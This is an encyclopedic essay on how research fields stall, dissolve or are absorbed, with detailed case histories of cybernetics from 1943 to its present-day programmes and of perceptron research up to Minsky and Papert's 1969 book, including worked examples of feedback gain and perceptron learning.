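# Research fields that stalled or dissolved before reaching critical mass

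## What counts as a stalled, dissolved or absorbed field

A research field is a community of researchers who share questions, methods and places to publish, and who recognise one another as colleagues. Fields usually start small, with a few people, a conference and perhaps one sympathetic funder. Some grow until they have departments and degree programmes and could easily survive the loss of their founders. Others stop growing but continue with a handful of people, and others break up entirely. Occasionally, the ideas of a field that broke up reappear years later in another field, under another name.

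Scholars have studied how fields begin far more than how they end. In 2005, the sociologist Scott Frickel published a theory with Neil Gross of how intellectual movements form inside science. Frickel holds that such movements last only for a limited time. Yet when Muehlhauser (2014) asked him in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* what follow-up work he would most like to see, his answer included research on how movements emerge and decline over the long run.

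One could also define a field by its content. The philosopher Darden (1978), in *Discoveries and The Emergence of New Fields in Science*, listed a central problem, the facts that bear on it, expectations about what a solution should look like, techniques, and theories. The list describes well what colleagues share, but it leaves out the colleagues, and a problem and its theories can remain in a library long after everyone who cared about them has gone. The mathematician Whiteley (1999), in *The Evolution of Mathematical Theories*, repeats such a story about invariant theory, a branch of algebra that studies expressions that stay the same when the coordinates change. Whiteley's thesis adviser visited the university in Edinburgh after the death of a Professor Turnbull, supposedly the last invariant theorist. The hosts offered him anything he wanted from Turnbull's office, because nobody there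 was interested in the material.

A research agenda is a programme within a field, often sustained by one group and one or two funders. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, contains dozens of agendas. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) has an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which means using simple tools for reading a model's internal workings on concrete safety problems, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole network. The entry lists the agenda's aim, how the work should reduce danger, some of the people involved and an estimate of staff numbers. A single group can end an agenda by changing its mind, and the surrounding field may be unaffected, but a field ends only when many more people leave.

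### What a field needs to last

A field needs recruits, money, posts, places to publish, and some way to tell progress from its absence.

Recruits to a new field are mostly young. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, studied how Feynman diagrams, a pictorial method for organising calculations in particle physics, spread through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. In each country, more than 80 percent of the early adopters were graduate students or postdocs. Older physicists generally did not switch to the new method. Young recruits then need jobs, and small fields have few. Whiteley recalls that moving from invariant theory into geometry drastically cut the number of university positions within reach.

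Funding can supply much of what a field lacks. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied the history of several young fields for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and concluded that obvious methods such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres often work. In bioethics, the Kennedy Foundation paid for a new institute at Georgetown University in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It is an example of an institutional home, meaning a department, institute, society or degree programme that gives a field lasting posts and students. The Hastings Center, founded earlier, started a periodical that soon became the leading bioethics journal.

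Progress is harder to buy, or even to recognise. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered the best-known test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a research programme is progressive if its successive theories predict surprising new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep turning out false. One of Lakatos's main examples of success was the return of Halley's comet on the path that Newton's theory implied. The test suits physics better than mathematics or engineering, where people look for proofs or for machines that work. But every field needs an equivalent shared method, meaning a technique or test that lets its members build on and check one another's work. Without one, a grant committee has no good way to tell whether a field has had a slow decade or reached a dead end, and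 the field's members may not either.

### Critical mass

A field reaches critical mass when it is large and connected enough to replace lost people and money without its founders' efforts. Its take-off is the period when it passes that point.

A field of 40 people might lose 6 a year to retirement, other subjects and better-paid work. If every 10 members attract one recruit a year through teaching, papers and conversation, the field gains 4 people and shrinks by 2 in the first year. An outside funder could hold it steady by paying for 2 more recruits a year. If every 10 members attracted two recruits, the field would gain 8 people in the first year and grow without outside help. The table projects these three cases over later years, assuming that the rates stay fixed and 15 percent of members leave each year.

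| Recruits per 10 members each year | Extra recruits paid for from outside each year | Change in first year | Size after 10 years | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 24 | 14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | 65 | 106 |

The subsidised field in the middle row can look healthy because its headcount is steady and it keeps publishing papers. If the funder leaves, though, it drops into the top row, and probably does worse than that, since people whose grants end tend to leave early. Growth doesn't prove that a field has passed critical mass either. If the funder doubles its support to 4 extra recruits a year, the field grows more and more slowly until it reaches a limit set by the grant, which is 80 people, where departures (12) equal arrivals (8 plus 4).

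Bettencourt and colleagues apply the same principle using models from epidemiology. An idea spreads if each adopter brings in, on average, more than one other person while they remain an adopter. In the example, the average member stays for about 6.7 years (1 divided by 0.15). If every 10 members bring in one recruit a year, each member recruits an average of 0.67 people before leaving. If they bring in two a year, the average is 1.33. For Feynman diagrams, the simplest model gave average estimates between about 6 and 17, depending on the country, so nobody had to subsidise their spread. The diagrams were a useful tool in a discipline that was already expanding fast, which is a much easier position than that of a new field trying to establish itself.

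The number of recruits each member of a field brings in depends partly on the field's size. Forty scattered people may be unable to fill a journal or staff a doctoral programme, while a hundred who know one another's work may manage both, which makes it easier for each of them to attract students. Critical mass is the point at which these advantages push recruitment above losses.

The example's loss of 15 percent a year is close to the rate at which recent entrants leave some disciplines. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, followed scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000, and found that about a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. That is roughly 7 or 8 percent a year, but it doesn't count those who moved to a different field and kept publishing. The Scientist's *Scientists Don't Stay for Long in Their Jobs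 Anymore* reported a study of astronomy, ecology and robotics that does measure departures from a discipline. Half of recent entrants left within five years, or about 13 percent a year. In the 1960s it took 35 years for half to leave, about 2 percent a year. At that rate the field of 40 would have lost less than one member a year and grown on one recruit per 10 members. These figures are only a rough guide to a whole field, because entrants leave more readily than established professors. Still, a small field in 1960 probably needed far fewer recruits to survive than the same field would need now.

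The phrase "critical mass" has an understandably poor reputation in research policy. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) complains that people had long used it without a proper definition, and *Academic research groups* (2015) reports that several citation studies found no minimum size below which a research group's work is poor. Both works concern the quality of individual groups, not a field's ability to replace its members. The thresholds that researchers have measured for whole fields concern how co-author networks become connected.

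### Stall, dissolution, absorption and revival

A field has stalled when it has lastingly stopped growing but some people still work in it under its name. A falling share of all papers is easily mistaken for a stall. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) found that 66 of the 72 fields it analysed on the preprint server arXiv fit a single curve of rise and decline, but it measured each field's share rather than its number of papers. The total number of papers was doubling every six years, so a field whose share halved in that time was still publishing as many papers as before.

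A field dissolves when its community ends, whether or not its ideas survive. The blog post *Dead Sociologies* applies a similar test to traditions within sociology. It counts functionalism, postmodernism and rational choice as dead in American sociology because they could not reproduce themselves at the core of the profession, though it adds that they may be popular elsewhere. A dissolved field has been absorbed if other fields take over its problems, methods or people.

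Revival is renewed growth of a stalled or dissolved line of work. Whiteley describes one in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of objects such as points, polyhedra and packed spheres. The University of Toronto had been home to Donald Coxeter, perhaps the best-known geometer of the twentieth century, but it did not replace members of his school as they retired or died. By 1999 Whiteley saw the subject reviving, largely because structural engineers and designers of computer graphics and drafting software needed it. German and Austrian universities had never let geometry decline to the same extent, so the stall was partly specific to North America. This is the testimony of one geometer with a stake in the subject, but unfilled posts are a concrete sign of a stall.

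### Telling absorption from failure

When a field's name disappears, its former members often maintain that its ideas won anyway. Sometimes they are right. Three questions help to check:

1. Is anyone still working on the field's problems?
2. Are its methods still in use?
3. Did anything valuable lapse because no successor took it up?

A field counts as absorbed if researchers in other fields are pursuing its problems with its methods and nothing valuable was lost. It counts as failed if nobody is working on its problems, its methods are forgotten, and something valuable was lost.

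A field can fit more than one of these categories. By 1992, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, had dissolved in most universities. Joslyn and Heylighen pointed out that January, in the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics*, that people in artificial intelligence, neural networks and complex systems were working on questions cyberneticians had posed decades earlier. Many cybernetic concepts were also in daily use, though the people using them seemed to have forgotten where they came from. In those two respects, other fields had absorbed cybernetics. But few academic programmes supported its central ambition, a general theory that would hold across all these domains, and no other field had clearly taken it up.

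Whether that was a loss depends on how valuable one considers the general theory. Even Joslyn and Heylighen, who wanted it to succeed, conceded that its abstractions could become so remote from everyday problems that nobody could test them. Readers who take that concession seriously will conclude that the successor fields kept the useful part, while those who think a general theory was within reach will see a serious failure.

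The question about lapsed work is the hardest to answer in practice because it concerns research that nobody did, the people best placed to judge have usually moved on, and records are poor. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of the AI safety survey, reported that researchers had almost no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned or merely renamed, or why.

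### Dated verdicts and deserved endings

Whether a field counts as dead can depend on when it is judged, as invariant theory shows. The sociologist Charles Fisher published an article on its death in 1966, and the description was accurate then. Whiteley left the subject after realising that almost nobody wanted to read the results, but published part of the old thesis some 20 years later, when specialists in computational algebraic geometry wanted them. By 1999 mathematicians such as Bernd Sturmfels had revived the algorithmic problems that David Hilbert left behind in the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation of Lakatos, a degenerating programme can recover, so the most anyone can say is that it looks unhealthy now and that its prospects are poor.

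The reason for invariant theory's decline is debatable. One explanation is that the field had largely done its job once Hilbert settled its main existence question. Fisher's *The Last Invariant Theorists* focuses instead on the mathematicians and their social setting. Whiteley had heard one such story, that two leading algebraists had bad experiences with their thesis advisers and deliberately left the subject out of the textbook that shaped modern algebra. These explanations are compatible, but a funder would draw very different lessons from each.

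When a line of research ends because its central claim was wrong, science is working properly. In the 1960s a Soviet group under Boris Derjaguin reported a dense form of water with a low melting point, which others named polywater. Distillations, a history of science magazine, recounts that the British scientist J. D. Bernal thought it the most important discovery of the century in physical chemistry. Doubters objected that if this were the most stable form of water, all ordinary water touching it should have turned into it. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that Derjaguin now agreed with his former opponents that impurities caused the strange properties. After that, further study of polywater was unnecessary, and funding it would have been a waste.

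Publication counts can suggest this kind of failure. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, drew six warning signs from earlier literature and applied them to polywater and cold fusion. The signs include a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors and a preference for journals that publish short reports quickly. But sound work can also rise and fall quickly, for instance when a funder leaves, so judging whether a field deserved to end requires checking whether its claims held up.

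These questions arise in different ways in seven cases, listed here in chronological order. Cybernetics began in the 1940s. Research on perceptrons, early machines that learned from examples, came next; it halted around 1970 and returned in the 1980s as neural networks. The third case is artificial intelligence in the early 1970s, when American and British funders turned against much of it. Molecular manufacturing, the proposal to build products atom by atom, dates from 1981, and artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike behaviour in software, robots and chemistry, dates from 1987. The two most recent are machine ethics, which set out to build machines that can reason about right and wrong, and agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how a trustworthy one would reason.

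## Cybernetics, 1943 to the 1970s

The founders of cybernetics held that machines, animals and perhaps whole societies steer themselves through feedback, using information about the result of one action to shape the next. The idea came from a wartime gunnery problem. An anti-aircraft shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach its target's altitude, and by then the aircraft might be two miles further on, according to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015). Gunners had to aim at where they expected the aircraft to be, and fighter pilots swerved to make that position hard to predict.

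Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict an aircraft's position from the statistics of its recent path. The project failed, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and how they should be. Engineers already used this principle in steam-engine governors and thermostats, but Wiener extended it to everything that seems to pursue a goal.

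### Purpose as feedback

Suppose a searchlight points 8 degrees to the left of a stationary target. Once a second, a mechanism measures the error and turns the light towards the target by that error times a fixed number, which engineers call the gain. With a gain of 0.5, the light turns 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. Each new error is the old error multiplied by (1 − gain). The table shows the error in degrees, with a minus sign when the light points to the right of the target.

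| Gain | Start | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | After 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 | 40.5 |

The feedback is negative because each correction opposes the error. A gain between 0 and 2 eventually brings the light onto the target, though with a gain above 1 the light swings past it first. With a gain above 2, each swing is wider than the last.

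Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, described the same runaway swing in a machine that chases a moving light. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, and the three saw a resemblance to the swing seen in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The three researchers proposed that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This excited people, probably because a fault familiar to engineers had led to a hypothesis about the brain.

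The paper also defined behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way but not towards any final condition. A gun may serve its owner's purpose, but hitting the target is not part of how the gun itself works. A target-seeking torpedo is itself purposeful. Some purposeful acts run without feedback once they have begun. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight. Others involve prediction, as when a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

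Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by its own error. Scientists distrusted teleology, or explanation by goals, because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. In the searchlight example the cause is an error that exists now, so the objection doesn't apply.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. Their account was general because they looked only at an object's inputs and outputs and ignored its internal structure. At that level a cat and a torpedo fit one scheme, though they acknowledged deep differences in how organisms and machines work inside. An early restatement, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, gave another reason for treating them alike: a feedback loop carries information, and the energy involved doesn't matter.

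People disagreed from the start about whether cybernetics applied to societies. Some of its most enthusiastic early supporters were anthropologists and sociologists, but Wiener thought social life had too many variables for the mathematics to handle. In 1948 he wrote that friends who hoped otherwise showed "an excessive optimism".

### Conferences, societies and a few posts

The field's first meetings were a series of conferences in New York, which the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored between 1946 and 1953. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired them, and the guests included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and the British theorist Ross Ashby. The conferences were originally about "circular causal and feedback mechanisms in biological and social systems". The shorter name came from Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948),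 an unexpected bestseller, and the physicist Heinz von Foerster then proposed adding it to the conference title. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008), written by a participant in the field, is the main account of its organisation in America. British researchers had their own informal group, the Ratio Club, from 1949.

Permanent institutions came later and were small. Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, and it was the leading American centre until it lost its military funding in the 1970s. A few other American universities set up cybernetics programmes, but most closed when their founders retired or died.

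The American Society for Cybernetics was not founded until 1964, and it owed more to the Cold War than to the Macy conferences. The Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously, hoping to use it to run a planned economy, and people in Washington began to worry about a "cybernetics gap". A luncheon club whose members came from the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, IBM and elsewhere set up the society, and a National Science Foundation grant helped the society start the *Journal of Cybernetics*.

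The society then lost its journal in the early 1970s, when a dispute between its officers and the publisher went to arbitration and the publisher won. The journal continued without the society and printed mostly engineering papers, while the society's members were moving towards biology and the social sciences. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, and for a few years it had a rival based in Philadelphia. After the two merged, it usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to concentrate almost entirely on "second-order cybernetics", which treats the observer as part of the system under study, and membership fell to about 100.

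### The break with AI and the division of the estate

Artificial intelligence got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. According to Umpleby, people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to write useful programs split at that meeting. The two groups had little contact afterwards.

AI and cybernetics probably still overlapped after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener praised Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM as vital work and treated it as part of his own subject, though it was one of the best-known achievements in AI. The program scored positions by features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and adjusted the weight of each feature based on games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat Samuel.

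Pickering points to a difference between cybernetics and symbolic AI that mattered for longer than any one meeting. Symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by rules, modeled the brain as a thinker, while cyberneticians saw it as an organ that acts on the world and adjusts to the results. The cybernetic model was of little use to researchers who wanted a program to prove theorems, at least in the 1950s.

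AI was only one of the heirs:

- Control engineers took the mathematics of feedback and applied it to everything from thermostats to automated assembly lines. Their main professional body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, still has a Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society.
- Computer scientists took the work of von Neumann and Alan Turing on what a computing machine is, and AI and robotics grew from it.
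- Neuroscientists inherited a mathematical model of networks of nerve cells, which McCulloch published with Walter Pitts in 1943. Physiologists also took up feedback, and by 1961 Wiener considered its role in biology well established.
- Management theorists took the picture of an organisation that regulates itself. They took much less of the mathematics, and by 2008 "management cybernetics" was an interest of some members of a general systems society.

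By 1961 engineers had taken in so much of this that Wiener feared his book might now seem "trite and commonplace".

### Rival explanations of the decline

Historians disagree about when cybernetics ended, and the date affects which explanation looks best. Malapi-Nelson considers the original movement effectively dead by 1954. Wiener and von Neumann had both left the Macy conferences by 1951, the last conference was in 1953, and the American group never met again, even informally. On this view, the Illinois laboratory was a different project that used the old name. Umpleby, who took a doctorate at Illinois and later became president of the American society, treats the laboratory as the field's centre and continues his history into the 2000s. There are therefore two endings to explain, one in the early 1950s and one in the 1970s.

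Lost funding helps to explain the second ending of cybernetics, but not the first. According to the most familiar explanation, military agencies moved their grants to symbolic AI, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert put an end to the rival approach with a book on the limits of perceptrons. Malapi-Nelson observes that the book appeared 15 years too late to explain the first ending. The explanation also fits poorly with the 1960s, when the military was paying for most of the Illinois laboratory and fear of Soviet progress brought the field new support.

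Politics better explains an early decline. After Hiroshima, Wiener refused all military contracts and stayed in touch with Soviet colleagues, which made him suspect in the McCarthy years. But the Cold War later led to the creation of the American cybernetics society and its journal, so it is hard to say whether the Cold War helped or hurt the field overall.

A personal quarrel is another explanation that fits the early date. In 1951 Wiener abruptly broke with McCulloch, Pitts and their circle. Pitts, who had regarded Wiener as a father, burned his unfinished doctoral research. Oliver Selfridge, a younger member of the group, later said that the break had greatly damaged cybernetics. It surely hurt the American group, but the Ratio Club, across the Atlantic, was fading at the same time. The club met four times in 1953, three times in 1954 and twice in 1955, then held a last reunion in 1958.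 Historians of the club blame the travel, the cost and a loss of novelty, since cybernetics had become fairly mainstream. If a single quarrel could end the field, it was already well short of critical mass, and the quarrel doesn't explain why.

Umpleby suggests that cybernetics may never have come together as a movement because people in universities stayed in their home disciplines, and the programmes had no protection once their founders had gone. The later dates support this. Von Foerster, for instance, retired in 1976, and the laboratory did not continue without him. Umpleby adds that established disciplines often see fields that cut across them as a threat. That may be true, but it is a convenient explanation for a cybernetician, and it doesn't explain why a famous subject with rich backers won so few permanent posts in the 1950s.

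In Norway, cybernetics did get a university department. According to *The history of the Department of Engineering Cybernetics*, the engineer Jens Glad Balchen founded it in 1954 as a control engineering laboratory at what is now the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. It took the name cybernetics in 1972 to reflect its growing work in biology, oceanography and medicine, just as the field was losing ground in America. The Research Council of Norway's *Evaluation of Mathematics, ICT and Technology 2023-2024* (2024) counted 15 full professors and 96 PhD students there in October 2022. The department trains more than 80 percent of Norway's master's graduates in the subject, and Norwegian companies have paid for five of its professorships. So neither the name nor an interest in living things prevented a cybernetics department from lasting. But whereas the Macy group started with the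 general theory, the department started with an established engineering method, had employers who wanted its graduates, and expanded from there.

Another possible explanation is that cybernetics was too general to give its members common problems. Umpleby accepts a version of this from a 1996 dissertation by Eric Dent. Dent found that the systems sciences had departed from classical science along eight dimensions, including causality, self-organisation and the role of the observer. Each subfield chose its own combination of these, so each developed its own questions, language and methods. Mead had already said in 1968 that "the whole thing fragmented". There were signs of trouble from the first conferences. The biologist Max Delbrück attended and refused to return, and Bateson often got lost in the technical discussions.

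These signs appeared early enough to be relevant to both endings, and the 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" helps to explain them. By ignoring internal structure, the paper could compare a damaged cerebellum with a badly tuned machine, but anyone who wanted to know how a healthy cerebellum steadies the hand had to go back to physiology. Generality can't be the whole explanation, though, because information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting messages, was also very general and it succeeded.

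Malapi-Nelson explains the field's decline philosophically, as a failure of its idea of a machine. Cyberneticians defined a machine by its behaviour rather than by what it was made of, and two of their best theorists, Ashby and von Neumann, ran into problems as they developed this idea. Ashby extended it to learning and adaptation, which proved hard to mechanise. Von Neumann examined the McCulloch and Pitts networks as a model of the brain, found severe limitations, and turned to studying machines that could reproduce themselves. Malapi-Nelson argues that both men may have unintentionally undermined the theory they meant to advance.

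Timing is again a difficulty. Von Neumann put his doubts to Wiener in a letter in 1946, two years before Wiener's book made cybernetics famous, so if the flaw was fatal, its effects were slow to appear. Malapi-Nelson also concedes that Wiener probably didn't regard the networks as essential, and Ashby still called himself a cybernetician at Illinois. The argument explains von Neumann's drift away from cybernetics quite well, but it does less to explain what happened to everyone else. Engineers designing control systems could ignore the problem altogether.

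Finally, cybernetics may have suffered from its own success. Whitaker (2003), in *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond*, a history on the American society's website, asks whether the field was "cursed by success" because better-known descendants had hidden its contribution. The society could be expected to favor this explanation, but Wiener's 1961 preface independently supports it. Wiener wrote the preface when the field still had a working laboratory and the society did not yet exist.

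The lack of permanent posts and the success of the fields that grew out of cybernetics explain most of what happened to it, and they probably reinforced each other. A control engineer could use everything valuable in Wiener's work while holding a secure job in electrical engineering, and had no reason to risk a career on a cybernetics department. Increasingly, the people who kept the name were those whose interests fit no other field. The quarrel and the loss of military money then did more damage than they would have done to a field with 20 departments.

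### How much other fields absorbed

Successor fields took over the problems and methods of cybernetics but dropped its general theory. In doing so, they also lost the common language that Mead and others had hoped would let anthropologists and engineers work on the same problem.

Umpleby says researchers keep reinventing the field's ideas because there are no degree programmes to pass them on. He gives the example of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, whose writers rarely refer to cybernetics. Reinvention wastes effort, but it also suggests that the loss was temporary, since people who needed the ideas found them again. Second-order cybernetics, by contrast, kept a society and a following, especially in Europe, but it had stalled, with about 100 American members.

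### The name in 2025 and 2026

Tuddenham, an advocate for cybernetics, wrote in *What Cybernetics Actually Is* (November 2026) that almost nobody knew the field's name. Degree programmes that use the name have had mixed fortunes. The Norwegian department added 18.5 full-time academic posts in ten years, though the 2024 evaluators warned that it relied heavily on outside grants. In Britain, the University of Reading taught an undergraduate degree that followed Wiener's definition of cybernetics, but in 2015 the university decided to close the school that ran the degree. BBC News, in *Reading University Systems Engineering School to close*, gave the reasons as low enrolment, a deficit of almost £2 million and disappointing research results. The degree took no new students from 2016, and the university moved the school's strongest research into other departments.

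The most ambitious revival is at the Australian National University, which opened a School of Cybernetics in 2021. Its founder, the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, had joined the university from the chipmaker Intel, promising to create a new branch of engineering. The school's version of cybernetics draws heavily on art, literature and Indigenous knowledge, and few of its staff trained in engineering, computing or mathematics. It is closer to what Mead and Bateson wanted than to the work of Wiener's successors in engineering.

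The school is also small and expensive. The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style* cited leaked documents that put its 2023 revenue at A$258,000 and its expenses at A$7 million. Since 2019, 121 people had enrolled in the master's programme and 89 had graduated. The article describes the gap as a 30 percent dropout rate, but it also counts 23 students who were still enrolled or active. If the 121 includes them, only about nine people had left. A former senior academic told the newsletter that a university may reasonably subsidise a subject that loses money, and that the school could have a strategic case if it attracted more master's and research students.

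Bell became head of the university in 2024 and resigned from that post in September 2025, during a campaign of cuts she had led. The ANU School of Cybernetics survived, but its non-academic posts fell from 20 in 2023 to 8 by September 2025, while its academic posts rose from 18 to 22. The university also dropped "Cybernetics" from the name of the college that contains the school. In October 2026 the school was still running events under another director, Katherine Daniell, and had taken applications for its 2027 master's class, which was limited to 20 places.

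## Perceptron research and its halt, 1957 to 1972

Neural network research was one of the fields that grew out of cybernetics. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, began work on the perceptron, a machine that could learn by adjusting the connections between its units. These units were like McCulloch and Pitts's model nerve cells, which either fire or stay silent. By the early 1960s the perceptron had started a small field, with rival machines in California and funding from the US Navy and Army. By the early 1970s hardly anyone in American AI was working on neural networks.

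The usual explanation is that a book ended perceptron research in 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) provides the best evidence for and against that explanation. It is a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with the people who built the machines, the officials who funded them, and Marvin Minsky, their best-known critic.

### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark 1, filled a room. It had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid. Fixed, mostly random wires ran from the sensors to 512 association units, and adjustable connections ran from those to eight response units. Each adjustable connection had a weight that a small motor changed by turning an electrical control.

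A response unit multiplies each signal it receives by the connection's weight and adds the results. If the sum reaches a threshold, the unit fires, which means it outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

To train the machine, someone shows it a pattern and compares its answer with the right one. If the answer is right, the weights stay the same. If the unit didn't fire when it should have, the weight of every active connection increases by a fixed amount. If it fired when it shouldn't have, those weights decrease by the same amount.

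Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "and", which means firing only when both inputs are on. Its threshold is 1.5, its starting weights are 2 and 0, and each correction is 0.5. (Researchers often let the threshold change as well, but here it stays fixed.) The trainer shows the four possible patterns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, again and again. The unit makes four mistakes:

| Mistake | Inputs | Weighted sum | Output | Right answer | New weights |
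|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 and 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 and 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 and 0.5 |

With the final weights, the sums for the four patterns are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the unit fires only for the last pattern.

In 1960 Rosenblatt published a theorem about this procedure. If some set of weights solves the task and every pattern keeps coming back, training will find a solution after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Minsky later said that he hadn't believed the claim at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem doesn't establish whether suitable weights exist for a given task, and training can take a very long time even when they do.

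After a Navy press event in July 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The demonstration was a simulation on an IBM 704 computer, which correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The perceptron treated two patterns as similar if they covered much the same part of the retina, so it could not recognize that a square on the left and a square on the right were the same shape. Rosenblatt admitted this in print that year. His stated aim was more modest than the headlines. In a 1960 answer reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron* (2025), he hoped to duplicate human learning "if it is possible to do so", or at least to understand it.

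### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the task of firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit has to satisfy four conditions:

1. With both inputs off, it stays silent, so 0 < *t*.
2. With only the first on, it fires, so *a* ≥ *t*.
3. With only the second on, it fires, so *b* ≥ *t*.
4. With both on, it stays silent, so *a* + *b* < *t*.

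Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it then sends −2 to the output unit. If the two direct connections have weights of 1 and the output threshold is 0.5, the sums for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output unit fires only for 01 and 10.

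This was already known in 1969, since a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins had explained both the limit and the remedy. The argument also doesn't rule out computing exclusive-or on Rosenblatt's full machine, because an association unit wired to both inputs can serve as the extra unit. The important issue for a real perceptron was how much of the retina each association unit had to be connected to.

### What the 1969 book proved

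Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up that question in *Perceptrons* (1969). They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of retina points from which any one association unit receives input. They wrote that "if we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory", since an association unit that received input from every point and could calculate anything from it could do the perceptron's whole task alone.

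Minsky and Papert's most severe result concerns parity, the task of telling whether the number of active points on the retina is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity for a retina of two points. To compute parity, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to every point on the retina. On the Mark 1, that unit would need 400 connections, but the machine allowed at most 40.

Connectedness means that all the active points belong to a single object. Minsky and Papert proved that the order needed to detect it increases without limit as the retina grows. On a 100-by-100 grid, some association units would each need input from many hundreds of points.

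They also proved that a perceptron fails at connectedness if each association unit receives input from only a small patch of the retina. The proof applies the exclusive-or argument on a larger scale. It uses four long figures that differ only at their left and right ends, which are too far apart for any unit to cover both. The first figure is in separate pieces. Changing either end alone joins them, but changing both leaves the figure in pieces again. For the perceptron to classify the two connected figures correctly, each change alone must raise the response unit's sum to the threshold. Both changes together raise it further, so the unit also fires for the fourth figure, which isn't connected.

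All these results concern networks with one layer of adjustable weights and no feedback loops. Nobody seriously disputed them within those limits, but people disagreed about their importance. Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer could test for parity or connectedness with a short program and very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see either property at a glance. Nobody can glance at a newspaper photograph and tell whether it has an odd number of dots. That is a fair answer if the perceptron is a model of human vision, but a poor one for the Army, which wanted a machine to classify map symbols and aerial photographs of tanks.

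The book had no theorem about networks with more adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Block objected that they had mistaken the simple perceptron, a temporary starting point, for the finished design. Rosenblatt's group had studied it first because it was simple, and regarded the more complicated networks as mostly unexplored.

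### The missing training method

Researchers knew that extra layers would help, but they didn't know how to train them. When only one layer is adjustable, the trainer knows what every response unit should have done, but with two, the trainer knows the right final answer and not what each unit in the middle should have contributed to it. All-or-nothing thresholds made this harder. A small change to a weight in the middle usually leaves the output unchanged and occasionally reverses it, so the trainer rarely learns whether the change was in the right direction. Backpropagation, the method that later got around this problem, became widely known only in the 1980s.

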